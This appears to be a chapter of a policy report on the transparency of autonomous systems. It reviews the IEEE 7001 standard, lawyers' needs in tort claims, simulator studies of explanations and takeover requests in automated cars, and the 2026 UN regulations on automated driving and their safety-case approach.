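Lawyers are the audience whose needs are easiest to state, because the law specifies what a claimant must prove. *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, by Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, describes the elements of a tort claim, a civil suit for compensation. A claim against a producer usually depends on whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the harm. A claim against a user depends on whether the user was at fault, meaning they breached a duty of care, and whether that breach caused the harm.

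| Issue | What the court has to find out | Where IEEE 7001 might help |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | Whether a sensor failed, whether the maker had prepared the system for that setting, and how often the whole fleet malfunctions | Certifiers' documents; investigators' log |
| Fault | When the user could rely on the system, what they knew, and whether they could override it | User manual; log of user commands |
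| Causation | What happened, and whether the defect or breach contributed to it | Investigators' log, especially with reasons |

The right-hand column does not include the scale for lawyers. The first four levels of that scale, as nextVac applies them, cover certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance processes, and audit trails for all of these. They show how careful the company was, but EU product liability does not depend on carelessness, so the investigators' log will often be more useful to a claimant there. None of the levels that Winfield and colleagues describe requires failure rates across a fleet, which Buiten and colleagues think courts may need.

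Current explanation methods supply only some of this. Many highlight which parts of an input mattered to a decision, and they suit experts who understand both the system and the tool. Language models can put an explanation into plain words, but may get it wrong. Counterfactual explanations look closest to what a court needs, because they identify what would have had to be different for the system to act otherwise. Buiten and colleagues object that these methods do not yet separate causation from correlation well enough.

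Suppose a tool reports that a delivery robot that crashed at a bus shelter would have stopped if the camera image had been brighter. A claimant might argue that the maker should have fitted a lamp. But the tool changed only the brightness of the image. A real lamp would also have changed the reflections in the glass, and the robot might still have driven on. The court needs a test with a lamp to decide whether the missing lamp caused the crash.

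Buiten and colleagues reply in part that a court may not need to know exactly what happened inside the machine. It can ask whether the producer tested the system for the place where it was used and marketed it responsibly. They would require producers to explain how they dealt with unpredictability, so that "it's AI, so we don't know" is no defence. They also suggest that the law might treat a system as defective if a more explainable design was feasible and reasonable. That would give producers a reason to build in the higher levels of IEEE 7001, whereas the standard itself gives them none. But their paper is a research agenda by a lawyer and two computer scientists, who did not survey judges or review decided cases.

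### What the levels rest on

The levels rest mostly on expert judgement. The working group chose a scale of 0 to 5 early on, as a compromise between fine gradations and levels that people could tell apart. Winfield and colleagues report no study of users, investigators or lawyers to support the order of the levels, and they admit that it was sometimes hard to foresee why an audience would want transparency. Nine of the paper's thirteen authors listed universities as their affiliations and four listed companies, but none listed a court, a regulator or an accident investigation body.

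Later research supports some of the choices in IEEE 7001. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy. Of the users, 28% said current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders. This fits the idea that information designed for one audience can fail another. But the three groups largely agreed on what they wanted transparency to achieve, and each had privacy among its top two goals.

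Needs also changed with the task. When users imagined asking a chatbot a low-stakes question, 12% ranked limits on what the system should be used for among their three most useful features, compared with 44% when they imagined a question about their health. The IEEE scale for users grades how well a system explains its behaviour, and Winikoff and colleagues criticise the standard for leaving out how well the system works and how confident it is. Smith and colleagues' respondents rated chatbots and similar tools, so the result may not carry over to robots, but a care robot's owner would plausibly want to know its limits too.

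Winikoff and colleagues also doubt that the audiences are as distinct as the standard makes them, citing interviews in which people took the viewpoints of several roles at different times. This seems a fairly minor problem for IEEE 7001, since both scales can serve a nurse who uses a robot and later gives evidence about it.

A higher level of transparency is usually better for investigators, if someone protects the data, but it is much less clear whether it is better for users. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which data scientists became overconfident in a model when given tools for explaining it, and worry that people will trust machines too readily in the same way. A system that interprets its own behaviour for a user may also introduce errors that a plain log would not contain. The users' scale seems to rank features by how hard they are to build, so a "what if" function ranks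 above a manual, but an anxious patient might do better with the manual. Experiments with passengers in automated cars test some of this directly.

Winfield and colleagues answer two other objections. The first is that the standard does not tell engineers how to achieve any of the levels. They concede this, but think the standard's strength is its two clear procedures, one for specifying transparency and one for assessing it. The second is that several higher levels need techniques that are not ready, particularly for systems that learn, so assessing such systems may seem pointless. They reply that an assessment is most useful when it exposes a gap. This is a persuasive reason to assess learned systems, but it does not help a buyer who needs one that reaches level 4 now.

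### Who uses it

No regulator, law or procurement rule appears to have made IEEE 7001 compulsory by late 2026. In the closest official assessment, *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), European Commission researchers compared the standard's October 2021 draft with the proposed EU AI Act, scoring from 0 to 1 how fully and deeply it covered each article. The draft scored 0.75 on record keeping, 0.38 on human oversight and only 0.22 on transparency towards users. The last score was low because the Act requires specific contents in the instructions for use, while the standard is mostly about explaining a system's behaviour.

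They recommended looking for ways to use the material on record keeping. But they found words such as "detailed" and "appropriate" too loose for uniform assessment, and thought that some of the top levels might require experimental methods unsuitable for a European harmonised standard. The standard may also have been at a disadvantage because it came from IEEE. European standards bodies have agreements for adopting work from two other international organisations, ISO and IEC. By July 2026 a European committee was drafting its own standards on logging, transparency and human oversight, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

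Voluntary use is harder to measure. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists no use cases for the standard, but it relies on users to submit them. Winfield and colleagues would measure success by whether other groups developed versions for particular fields, such as cars and healthcare, where the requirements could be more precise. IEEE lists no active projects for the working group.

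## Experiments on what people in automated cars need explained

The working group behind IEEE 7001 ranked explanations for users largely by judgement. Lawmakers who require "clear" or "sufficient" information similarly assume that somebody knows what the recipient needs. Researchers have tried to find out what people need, mostly by varying what the car tells them in a driving simulator and measuring the effect.

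The experiments measure four things. Liking is whether people find an explanation pleasant or satisfying. Trust is whether they say they would rely on the car. Understanding is whether they know what the car is doing and why. Safe performance is whether they drive, or take over from the car, without coming close to an accident. These measures often do not rise together, so a driver who understands the car better may not like it more or use it more safely.

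### The message drivers disliked most

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, studied a car that leaves the steering to a person but brakes by itself in an emergency. Sixty-four students, aged 18 to 27, drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. When a jaywalker or a piece of debris appeared, a recorded voice spoke about a second before the car braked. The students were in four groups of 16:

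- One group heard how the car was acting ("Car is braking").
- One heard why ("Obstacle ahead").
- One heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead").
- One heard nothing.

Students who heard a reason for the car's actions accepted the car more readily. They rated it 24.3, apparently out of 40, on an index of qualities such as "helpful" and "reliable", compared with 21.4 among the others. Students drove most safely when the message combined the reason with how the car was acting. They strayed over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only how the car was acting. But drivers liked the combined message least and felt more anxious, annoyed and frustrated with it than with the reason alone, so a car maker that chose its messages by customer satisfaction would have dropped it.

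Koo and colleagues suspect that the message "Car is braking" makes drivers feel the car is in charge, and so pay less attention even to the steering, which is still their job. They think the combined message annoys drivers because it gives them too much to process in a second. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment measured neither workload nor the sense of being in charge.

The safety result is also weaker than it looks. The experiment recorded six safety measures, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only the road-edge count differed between groups. The reported test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.011, which would not pass a strict correction for testing six measures (about 0.008). Among students who did not hear how the car was acting, hearing the reason made no difference to their driving. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that "Car is braking" is a bad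 message on its own, but not that drivers need an explanation to drive safely.

### Explanations that are wrong

The car in Koo and colleagues' study always explained its actions correctly, but a real car's explanations will sometimes be wrong. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested how such errors affect people. They showed 232 people in the United States videos of a simulated self-driving car, each lasting 10 to 30 seconds. Every participant saw nine situations, three times each. The car drove identically and lawfully all three times, and only the explanation changed. When it braked for a pedestrian, for example, it might correctly report "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road", give the wrong reason (a cyclist), or get both the action and the reason wrong ("Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road").

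After each video, participants gave ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rather rely on the car in that situation or drive themselves.

| Average response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Share of choices to rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
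| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The last row surprised the researchers because the driving was the same in every column. Mistakes that would have caused a crash if the car had done what it announced lowered confidence in the car by roughly another half point. Participants also rated the accuracy of explanations as more important to their decisions than the car's driving, although Kaufman and colleagues concede that the experiment drew attention to the explanations.

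Whether the participants judged the car reasonably depends on how it produces its explanations. If an explanation reports what the driving software detected, calling a pedestrian a cyclist is a sign of poor perception, and passengers should think less of the car. If a separate program writes the explanation afterwards, the mistake may have nothing to do with the driving. Participants could not tell which kind of car they were watching. Kaufman and colleagues consider giving riders separate indicators for the two systems, but warn that this could mislead them if the systems are connected. Nobody can check whether an explanation is true, which is the same gap that Winikoff and colleagues found in IEEE 7001.

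The experiment had no videos without explanations, so it cannot show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Kaufman and colleagues nevertheless advise makers to be confident that explanations are accurate before deploying them, and otherwise perhaps to leave them out. Bad explanations sharply lowered ratings of the individual videos, but participants' general trust in automated vehicles was no different after the 27 videos than before. The only change was that they felt they understood less well why such vehicles make their decisions.

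### Passengers who cannot take over

A passenger in a driverless taxi has less use for an explanation than a driver does, because there is not much to do with it. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, put 39 people in a virtual-reality simulator for three rides of about four minutes each. They could not take control, but could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. The car obeyed the rules of the road and avoided collisions on every ride. It announced what it saw and why it acted, in one of three ways:

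1. Vague messages called every moving vehicle a "vehicle", every pedestrian a "road user" and every traffic light a "traffic sign". Wording like this hides most mistakes.
2. Specific messages named what the car had detected, and 1 of the 22 was wrong. The car called another car a van.
3. Specific messages again, but 12 of the 24 were wrong. The car reported, for instance, that a green traffic light was switched off.

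On a seven-point scale, passengers rated their anxiety at 2.81 with the vague messages, 2.79 with the mostly correct ones and 3.93 with the error-filled ones. They pressed the button about twice per ride with the vague or mostly correct messages and five times with the error-filled ones. They felt almost equally safe with the vague messages (4.89) and the mostly correct ones (4.93). The paper's abstract says that vague explanations made people feel less safe, but these ratings don't show that.

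Omeiza and colleagues chose errors that had no effect on the driving, so passengers arguably gained only worry from hearing about them. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to keep checking on the car. The worry was still reasonable, because a car that mistakes a green light for a broken one might eventually make a mistake that matters. Vague explanations would conceal a misidentified pedestrian whether it happened once or a dozen times, so a passenger's calm is not evidence that the car identifies objects correctly. The experiment did not control how many errors the vague explanations concealed.

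One compromise is to keep messages in the cabin simple and send the detail to people who can act on it. IEEE 7001's separate scales allow for this, but the compromise fails if the regulator receives only the simple messages.

Explanations can also affect understanding and trust differently when people only watch. In *Why Not Explain?*, a study of 101 people, explanations that gave causes helped participants understand driving events and perform better on tasks that involved assessing them, but did not directly improve their trust. In a survey of 30 people reported in *What's Happening* (2025), however, 27 believed that their trust in an automated vehicle would improve significantly if it could explain its actions. Asking people what explanations would do for them is much easier than running an experiment, but may well give a different answer.

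None of these studies tested what a passenger's safety might depend on, such as knowing how to stop the car, how to call for help, or when it is safe to get out.

### Taking back the wheel

Some cars drive themselves on certain roads and let the person at the wheel read or watch a film, as long as they take over when asked. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found no agreement on how early the request needs to come. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 seconds in one study to 19.79 in another. Experimenters recommended warnings of 5 to 15 seconds, and in one study older people preferred a 45-second warning to a 15-second one.

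Some of this disagreement is about definitions. The international standards body ISO measures takeover time from the request to the start of manual driving. Some researchers think manual driving starts when the driver's hands return to the wheel, and others when the driver first steers or brakes deliberately. The review also collected 38 different indicators of how well a takeover went and found no widely accepted criterion. A regulation that limited "takeover time" without settling these points would leave them to whoever wrote the test procedure.

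Average times are also a poor basis for a rule, because a minority of drivers take far longer than the rest. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average to begin steering or braking, and older drivers took 4.33, with standard deviations of 1.79 and 1.84. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for data with a long right tail, about 5% of the younger drivers and 8% of the older ones would still not have responded after seven seconds, a warning time that experimenters often use. The true figures may be lower, because these drivers had little time pressure and people react faster when they have less time. Another experiment in the review found no significant difference between age groups. Even 1% would be a lot of drivers if a popular car model issued takeover requests every day.

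The same three researchers tested the seven-second warning themselves in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). In a simulator, 57 people aged 18 to 72 each took over nine times at 100 km/h, with no traffic, light traffic or heavier traffic. Before each takeover they did a memory task at one of three levels of difficulty, watching a moving blue box and pressing a button when it returned to an earlier position. Then the car beeped and displayed "Please Take Over!", and they had to change lanes around a crash.

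Nobody crashed, but drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds. Across groups of drivers, the preferred warning rose with the time they took to respond:

preferred warning ≈ 6.14 + 0.86 × takeover time (in seconds)

Someone who needs two seconds to take over would like about 7.9 seconds of warning, and someone who needs five would like about 10.4. At 100 km/h the car covers 194 metres in seven seconds and about 290 metres in 10.4 seconds. A rule that lengthens the warning therefore also requires the car to detect the problem from further away, which may be harder to achieve.

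A harder memory task significantly reduced drivers' smallest time-to-collision, the seconds left before impact if nothing changed (p < 0.001). It did not significantly change how much extra time drivers said they wanted (p = 0.168), though they did report more worry about an accident. A maker that asked customers only whether the warning gave them enough time would have missed the reduced safety margin.

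Liang and colleagues recommend adding a buffer of about five to six seconds to each driver's predicted takeover time, because drivers with that much time left after they took control performed best. The experiment doesn't fully support this recommendation. Every driver got the same seven-second warning, so only those who responded within one second had six seconds left. Fast responders may have done better because they were better drivers or had easier traffic. The experiment didn't test whether a slow driver would do as well with an eleven-second warning. Drivers may also mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm.

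The request "Please Take Over!" doesn't tell the driver why, and there is limited evidence on what else a request should contain. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the warning time and the format of the request for 41 drivers, who had been watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone game or reading. It used the data mainly to build a model that predicts from a driver's first movements whether the takeover will go badly, so that the car can step in. It also cites evidence that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, the usual requirements for drivers, are only weak signs that a takeover will be safe.

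Information given well before a takeover request may be more promising. Omeiza and colleagues describe earlier work in which a display at the edge of the driver's vision showed how uncertain the automation was. Drivers with the display reported less workload and took over better. A driver who can see the car becoming less certain has a reason to put down a book early, whereas a reason given at the last second comes too late.

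*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) reports one study in which drivers preferred hearing an explanation just before an action to hearing it afterwards, and another, on real roads, in which people preferred explanations at risky moments to a continuous commentary. These preferences fit with the worry about overload in Koo and colleagues' experiment, but they don't show that a car that gives explanations only at risky moments is safer.

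### Trust that tracks reliability

Researchers call trust calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability. Suppose a car copes with almost every ordinary stretch of motorway but fails in 5% of roadworks, and an attentive driver would catch every failure. If 400 of 1,000 drivers entering roadworks rely on the car and stop watching, 20 of them meet a failure unprepared. If a friendlier voice persuades 600 to rely on the car, 30 are caught unprepared. If a blunt message that the car is bad at roadworks cuts the number relying on it to 100, only 5 are. Researchers who surveyed only how much drivers trust the car would wrongly conclude that the friendly voice worked better than the blunt message.

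This is why trust is a poor target for regulators. A maker can raise it without making the car safer, and one easy way is to make the explanations vaguer. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) identifies a gap between how safe driverless taxis are and how safe their users feel, and suggests that explanations could bridge it. Explanations would help where people are afraid of a safe taxi, but they would work just as well at reassuring people about an unsafe one.

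A better target is the difference between how often people rely on the car in situations it handles well and how often they rely on it in situations it handles badly. A maker could show test drivers both kinds of situation and check whether they step in at the right times. The main experiments described above could not measure this because the car always behaved correctly. Experiments on displaying uncertainty come closer to measuring it, and *When2Talk* (2026), reviewing the field, concludes that communicating uncertainty can help people judge a system's abilities more accurately.

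### Answers from people

*Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability* (Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that people keep each other's trust by answering for what they do. An answer can be an explanation, a justification, an apology, a promise or a penalty. This is broader than the approach of researchers who test explanations of braking and lane changes, who assume that passengers mostly want to know about the machine. Someone harmed by a system may want any of these answers, and software can offer few of them meaningfully.

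Researchers on the project interviewed 13 people who work in health, finance and government, including clinicians, data scientists and policy advisers. They then ran four focus groups of eight people, one for each of those fields and one for members of the public. In the early findings, people wanted to know how a system works, why it does what it does, and who else relies on it. For example, a patient might ask whether their own clinician uses the system often. When little was at stake, participants would accept answers from the system itself if the answers were accurate and brief and participants could ask follow-up questions. Organisations agreed that they should provide answers, but based their ideas of what people wanted on experience from before they used such systems.

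In the later analysis of the focus groups, people often needed answers about the future, and about how an organisation had built its values into a system, to find the system trustworthy. Professionals and the public also disagreed about what counts as harm. In an invented transport example, an operator might count only injuries, while a wheelchair user might also count a taxi that drove past them. If the operator alone decides which events need an explanation, events like the taxi driving past will probably never be explained.

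These findings call into question the focus of most experiments on cars, which test explanations of what the car is doing at that moment. Being told "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" doesn't help a passenger who wants to know whether the company has fixed the fault that caused a crash last month. But the groups were small and none was about cars, so they are more useful for choosing what to ask passengers than for predicting their answers.

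### Who took part

Most of the participants in these experiments were young, and none spent long in the cars. The mean age was 23.6 in Kaufman and colleagues' study and 23 in Sun and colleagues'. Most exposures lasted seconds or minutes. *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (2025) reports a trial of a new questionnaire for measuring mental workload in automated cars, in which 25 students drove for 15 minutes each. A commuter whose car has driven itself without trouble for a year may get bored and stop listening to it altogether, which experiments this short cannot show.

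Simulators may also change how people behave. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases that four vehicle manufacturers reported, compared with 2.72 seconds across the published studies. The manufacturers' drivers were probably trained testers who expected to intervene, so the gap shows that takeover time depends heavily on who is driving and where, but it doesn't prove that ordinary drivers respond faster on real roads.

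The experiments provided little evidence about older people and almost none about disabled people, who may have the most to gain from self-driving cars. Messages given only on a screen or only by voice would exclude blind or deaf passengers. One exception is *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a Toronto simulator study of takeover requests among older adults with and without cognitive impairment. Its participants had a ten-minute adaptation drive with a practice takeover before the two 12-minute test drives, which is more preparation than many people get with a new car.

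### What a rule could say

Regulators cannot wait for perfect experiments, and the UN's new rules for automated driving already have to say something about users. The evidence seems good enough to support a few requirements:

- A maker must show that its explanations match what the driving software detected and did, and report how often they don't. Kaufman and colleagues showed only that errors change attitudes, but a false message about what a car is doing is hard to defend in any case.
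- Makers must test takeovers with drivers who are doing whatever the car permits, such as reading, and must include older drivers. They must report the slowest responses as well as the average, and show what the car does when nobody responds.
- Satisfaction and trust surveys do not count as evidence of safety.
- If the messages in the cabin are simple, the regulator still gets the detailed record of what the car misperceived.

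A committee of psychologists and engineers would have to turn the second requirement into a test by choosing a sample of drivers, a set of distracting tasks, which of the 38 indicators to use and a pass mark. Other machines would need new tests, since pilots, for example, have far more training than drivers and usually more time.

The evidence does not support a standard wording, or a single number of seconds for every takeover. The advice to "say what the car is doing and why" rests on one count of road-edge crossings among 64 students, in a car they were steering themselves. The right number of seconds depends on the speed, the traffic and the driver. A rule that requires "sufficient" information for passengers has the least evidence behind it, because no one has worked out what the information should be sufficient for. If the purpose is to help passengers get out of trouble, a regulator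 could test whether they can find the stop button and reach a person who can help. That test would be easy to run with blind and deaf passengers too.

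## The 2026 UN regulation on automated driving and its safety case

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes common technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving. They apply to cars that can ask a person to take over and to cars with nobody at the wheel, but not to driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control. The forum set few numerical limits. In March, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts relied more on the maker's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring after release than on strict tests with a pass mark, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of a website that catalogues vehicle rules.

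### Two texts for two legal systems

The forum adopted largely the same requirements twice because its members regulate cars under two different treaties. Bennett Jones, a Canadian law firm, explains the difference in an article on Mondaq. Countries in the 1958 agreement require type approval before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The 1998 agreement also includes countries that never joined the 1958 one, such as China, the United States and Canada. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

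| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
| Main users | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, Canada, China |
| Effect | Binding on countries that apply it; an approval in one is valid in the others | A template that each country decides whether and how to write into its own law |
| Status in early December 2026 | Waiting for the objection period to end | Established by the June vote |

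Regulation No. 185 will probably take effect on 30 January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted and take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object before then. It will not bind a country that has objected or has given notice that it won't apply the regulation yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would probably enter into force in about a month, but the procedure for No. 185 takes longer.

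No. 26 has no such waiting period, but it has much less force. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the 1998 agreement should start the process of incorporating some or all of a global regulation into national law. If it decides it can't, it has to send the forum a written explanation.

### What a maker has to show

Suppose a company wants approval for a car that drives itself on motorways in dry weather at up to 110 km/h. These conditions are the car's operational design domain, and the company must define them before it can argue that the car is safe within them.

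It also needs a safety management system that covers the product's whole life and its suppliers, and the regulator audits this. The auditor examines the company more than the car, checking, for example, who can stop a software release and whether a supplier that changed the radar would have to tell anyone. The hope is that a company with sound processes will find problems that no regulator thought to test for. But auditors can easily end up checking documents rather than how the company works. Under the draft guidance for assessors, makers were expected to develop their staff's competence through structured training. A July proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have assessors check that training plans exist and are maintained, which is easier but would give them less information.

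The company then submits a safety case arguing that the car poses no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes this as the draft's "center of gravity". One claim for the motorway car might be that it does not hit vehicles stopped in its lane, because it detects them in time to stop. At 110 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 93 metres to stop. Evidence that it detects stopped vehicles at 200 metres would seem to leave plenty of room, but a good assessor would ask about a broken-down car that comes into view only when the van in front swerves around it, since the 200-metre range is no help there.

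Evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Simulation can repeat the swerving van thousands of times with different gaps and speeds, which no test track could do. But if the simulated camera never suffers from glare, the car can pass every run in low sun without being tested against glare. Makers therefore have to show that their simulations are credible and that they understand the simulations' limits. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, these requirements extend to the qualifications of individual staff. Sidley adds that regulators may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers, proposed in May that makers should analyse the root cause of any collision during testing. If the driving system had contributed,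 they would have to show before approval how they had dealt with the cause.

Once the car is on the road, the maker has to report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the permitted conditions. This works only if companies are candid with regulators, as Cruise was not after its 2023 crash. The Alliance complains that the injury threshold, "medical attention", could include someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy. More importantly, Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, says reports should include the miles driven, because crash counts mean little without them.

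Near-crashes may be more informative than crashes because they are more common. The European Commission tested possible warning measures on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best of the measures that GlobalAutoRegs lists, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, had an area under the curve of 0.883, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But the recordings were of human drivers, and software may fail in ways that have little to do with following too closely.

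The car must also have a recorder for investigators. In May the drafting group proposed that it keep camera images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after an event, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Images alone would not reach the higher levels of IEEE 7001's scale for investigators. In some newer cars a single neural network does everything from perception to decisions. Japan warned the group in October that such systems make it hard to find the root cause of an accident, and proposed examining whether they need their own requirements.

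The regulation also prohibits software from learning while driving in a way that changes its behaviour in real time, so that the car on the road stays the same as the one approved. It must be possible to switch the system off remotely.

### The competent and careful driver

The car must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", but no number defines that level of safety. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) treats the question of which collisions such a driver could prevent as an important research topic. It also contrasts precise requirements in the UN's earlier rule for lane-keeping systems, such as a minimum following distance, with general ones that have no metric.

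The working group let manufacturers choose how to define the driver and apply the comparison. Under the wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which grew out of a British proposal, manufacturers explain their choices. They can use a "reference driver" (a mathematical model of how a person would react), a behaviour-based approach, or both. They should allow for national differences. Assessors should not presume that any approach is better than another.

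The choice can decide whether a crash counts against the car. Suppose that the lorry in front of the motorway car drops its load, and the load comes to rest 80 metres ahead:

- A model driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 97 metres to stop from 110 km/h, and so hits the load.
- An automated car that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs 76 metres, and stops.
- An automated car that is slow to recognise the load and hits it has done no worse than the model driver, at least if the comparison is only about whether a collision occurs.

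A behaviour-based approach would presumably also cover what happened earlier. A careful driver who saw the load wobbling would have dropped back, and might have had 150 metres to stop. Reaction models capture little of good driving beyond quick reactions.

Comparing crash rates has the opposite problem, because ordinary drivers include drunk and distracted ones. The guidance requires makers to select and interpret such data appropriately but gives no rule for doing so. The Alliance objected that the benchmark has no objective criteria. Consumer Reports, which usually wants stricter rules than carmakers do, also urged NHTSA to clarify how it would measure equivalence. Letting makers explain their choice is defensible while the research is unfinished, but a company has an incentive to choose the easier comparison. Unless authorities compare their assessments, two cars could both be judged as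 good as a competent and careful driver while meeting different standards.

### Why there is no mileage test

Regulators could instead make a car drive until its record shows that it is safe enough. The statistics are the same as for the test drones discussed earlier. To show with confidence C that the death rate is below R per mile, an assessor needs this many miles without a death:

n = −ln(1 − C) / R

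In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this calculation to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, the required distance without a death is about 3.0 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

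Even then, the assessor would know only that the car was no worse than average. Measuring its death rate to within 20% either way would take about (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The benchmark should arguably be competent and careful drivers, not the average. If their death rate is half the average, the required distance doubles from 275 million miles to 550 million.

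Robotaxi companies have made the smallest of these figures look less unrealistic. Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Even if nobody had died in those miles, they would have supported only a claim of fewer than about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than twice the human rate. Waymo needed years of carrying the public to accumulate that mileage, so a rule that required it before approval would have kept the cars off the road. The maker of the motorway car could not use Waymo's miles either, since they came from a different system and mostly from city streets.

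Mileage is much more useful as evidence about injuries. Kalra and Paddock put these at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. A large fleet covers that distance quickly, but almost any fleet would have a reported injury along the way. The assessor would then have to compare rates, which is a strong reason to collect data on miles and crashes together after release, as Consumer Reports recommends.

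### What users get

The rules contain separate provisions for the people in the car, the group least able to read a safety case. AAMVA (2026), the association of American officials who license drivers and vehicles, summarises these provisions. The car must communicate its status and abilities clearly. Where a person may have to take over, it must make an appropriate request and allow a transition period. The design must prevent misuse, and users must get training and information.

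A car that needs a person as a fallback has to check continuously that this person is awake and correctly seated. In the carmakers' comments, the Alliance asked for more precise definitions because the draft did not specify how far back a seat may recline. It also noted that monitoring cameras work less well in some light and with some glasses, and that several American states restrict the collection of biometric data.

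In the autumn, some governments were already trying to tighten the takeover rules. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a non-profit group, submitted a set of changes in late September and early October. GlobalAutoRegs summarises them:

- The car would have to signal the handover visually and also by sound or vibration until it was complete, with stronger warnings if the person did not respond.
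- It would reduce its control gradually, and could take control back if the person was driving unsafely.
- If time ran out, it would stop in a safer position, such as on the hard shoulder, instead of handing over to somebody unprepared.
- Any film or game that the car itself provided would switch off at the start.
- Being in a position to operate the controls would replace touching the steering wheel as a condition, and the person would also have to show an appropriate response.

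The last change fits the evidence that Sun and colleagues cited against relying on hands on the wheel. The fourth would not affect reading a novel or using a phone. The countries also pointed out that the adopted text does not clearly define when a car-initiated handover begins. Researchers who measure takeover times disagree about this too.

It is unclear how much user research informed the provisions. AAMVA credits "years of international research and real-world experience" but names no study, and the summaries of the autumn proposals cite none either. Japan presented survey data for a different proposal, an exterior lamp that shows when the car is driving itself. About 70% of respondents in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany supported distinguishing automated from manual driving in this way. This shows that people want to know, but not that pedestrians would understand the lamp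 or cross the road more safely because of it. None of the user provisions that AAMVA or the Alliance describes requires manufacturers to test whether people understand the information the car gives them.

### Who drafted the rules, and the standards behind them

Regulators wrote the texts together with the industry they regulate. NHTSA describes five years of work by governments, carmakers, international standards organisations and others. This collaboration continues in a workshop on applying the rules, which first met on 15 October. Canada, France and Japan chair it, and its secretaries come from OICA, the carmakers' international association, and the TÜV Association, whose members inspect and certify vehicles. Some industry involvement is unavoidable because few people outside the industry know enough to write such rules. The European Transport Safety Council also took part in the autumn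 proposals, which modestly offsets the industry's influence.

The group put most of the detail in a separate guidance and interpretation document. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the document adds no obligations, its examples are not compulsory, and assessors should judge each safety case on its own merits. Participants at a July meeting in Brussels worked through nearly 60 changes to the document, and the forum plans to adopt it in March 2027. No. 185 should take effect about two months earlier, so the first applicants may have to work from a draft.

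Standards bodies have written much of what a maker would actually use as a method. The main ones for the motorway car would be:

| Standard | Subject | What it would deal with |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | The brake controller fails |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards when nothing has broken but the design falls short | Glare hides a stopped lorry |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity | Someone sends the car false data |
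| ISO 34503 | Describing the operational design domain | What "dry weather" means |
| UL 4600 | The safety case itself | Topics that the argument has to address |

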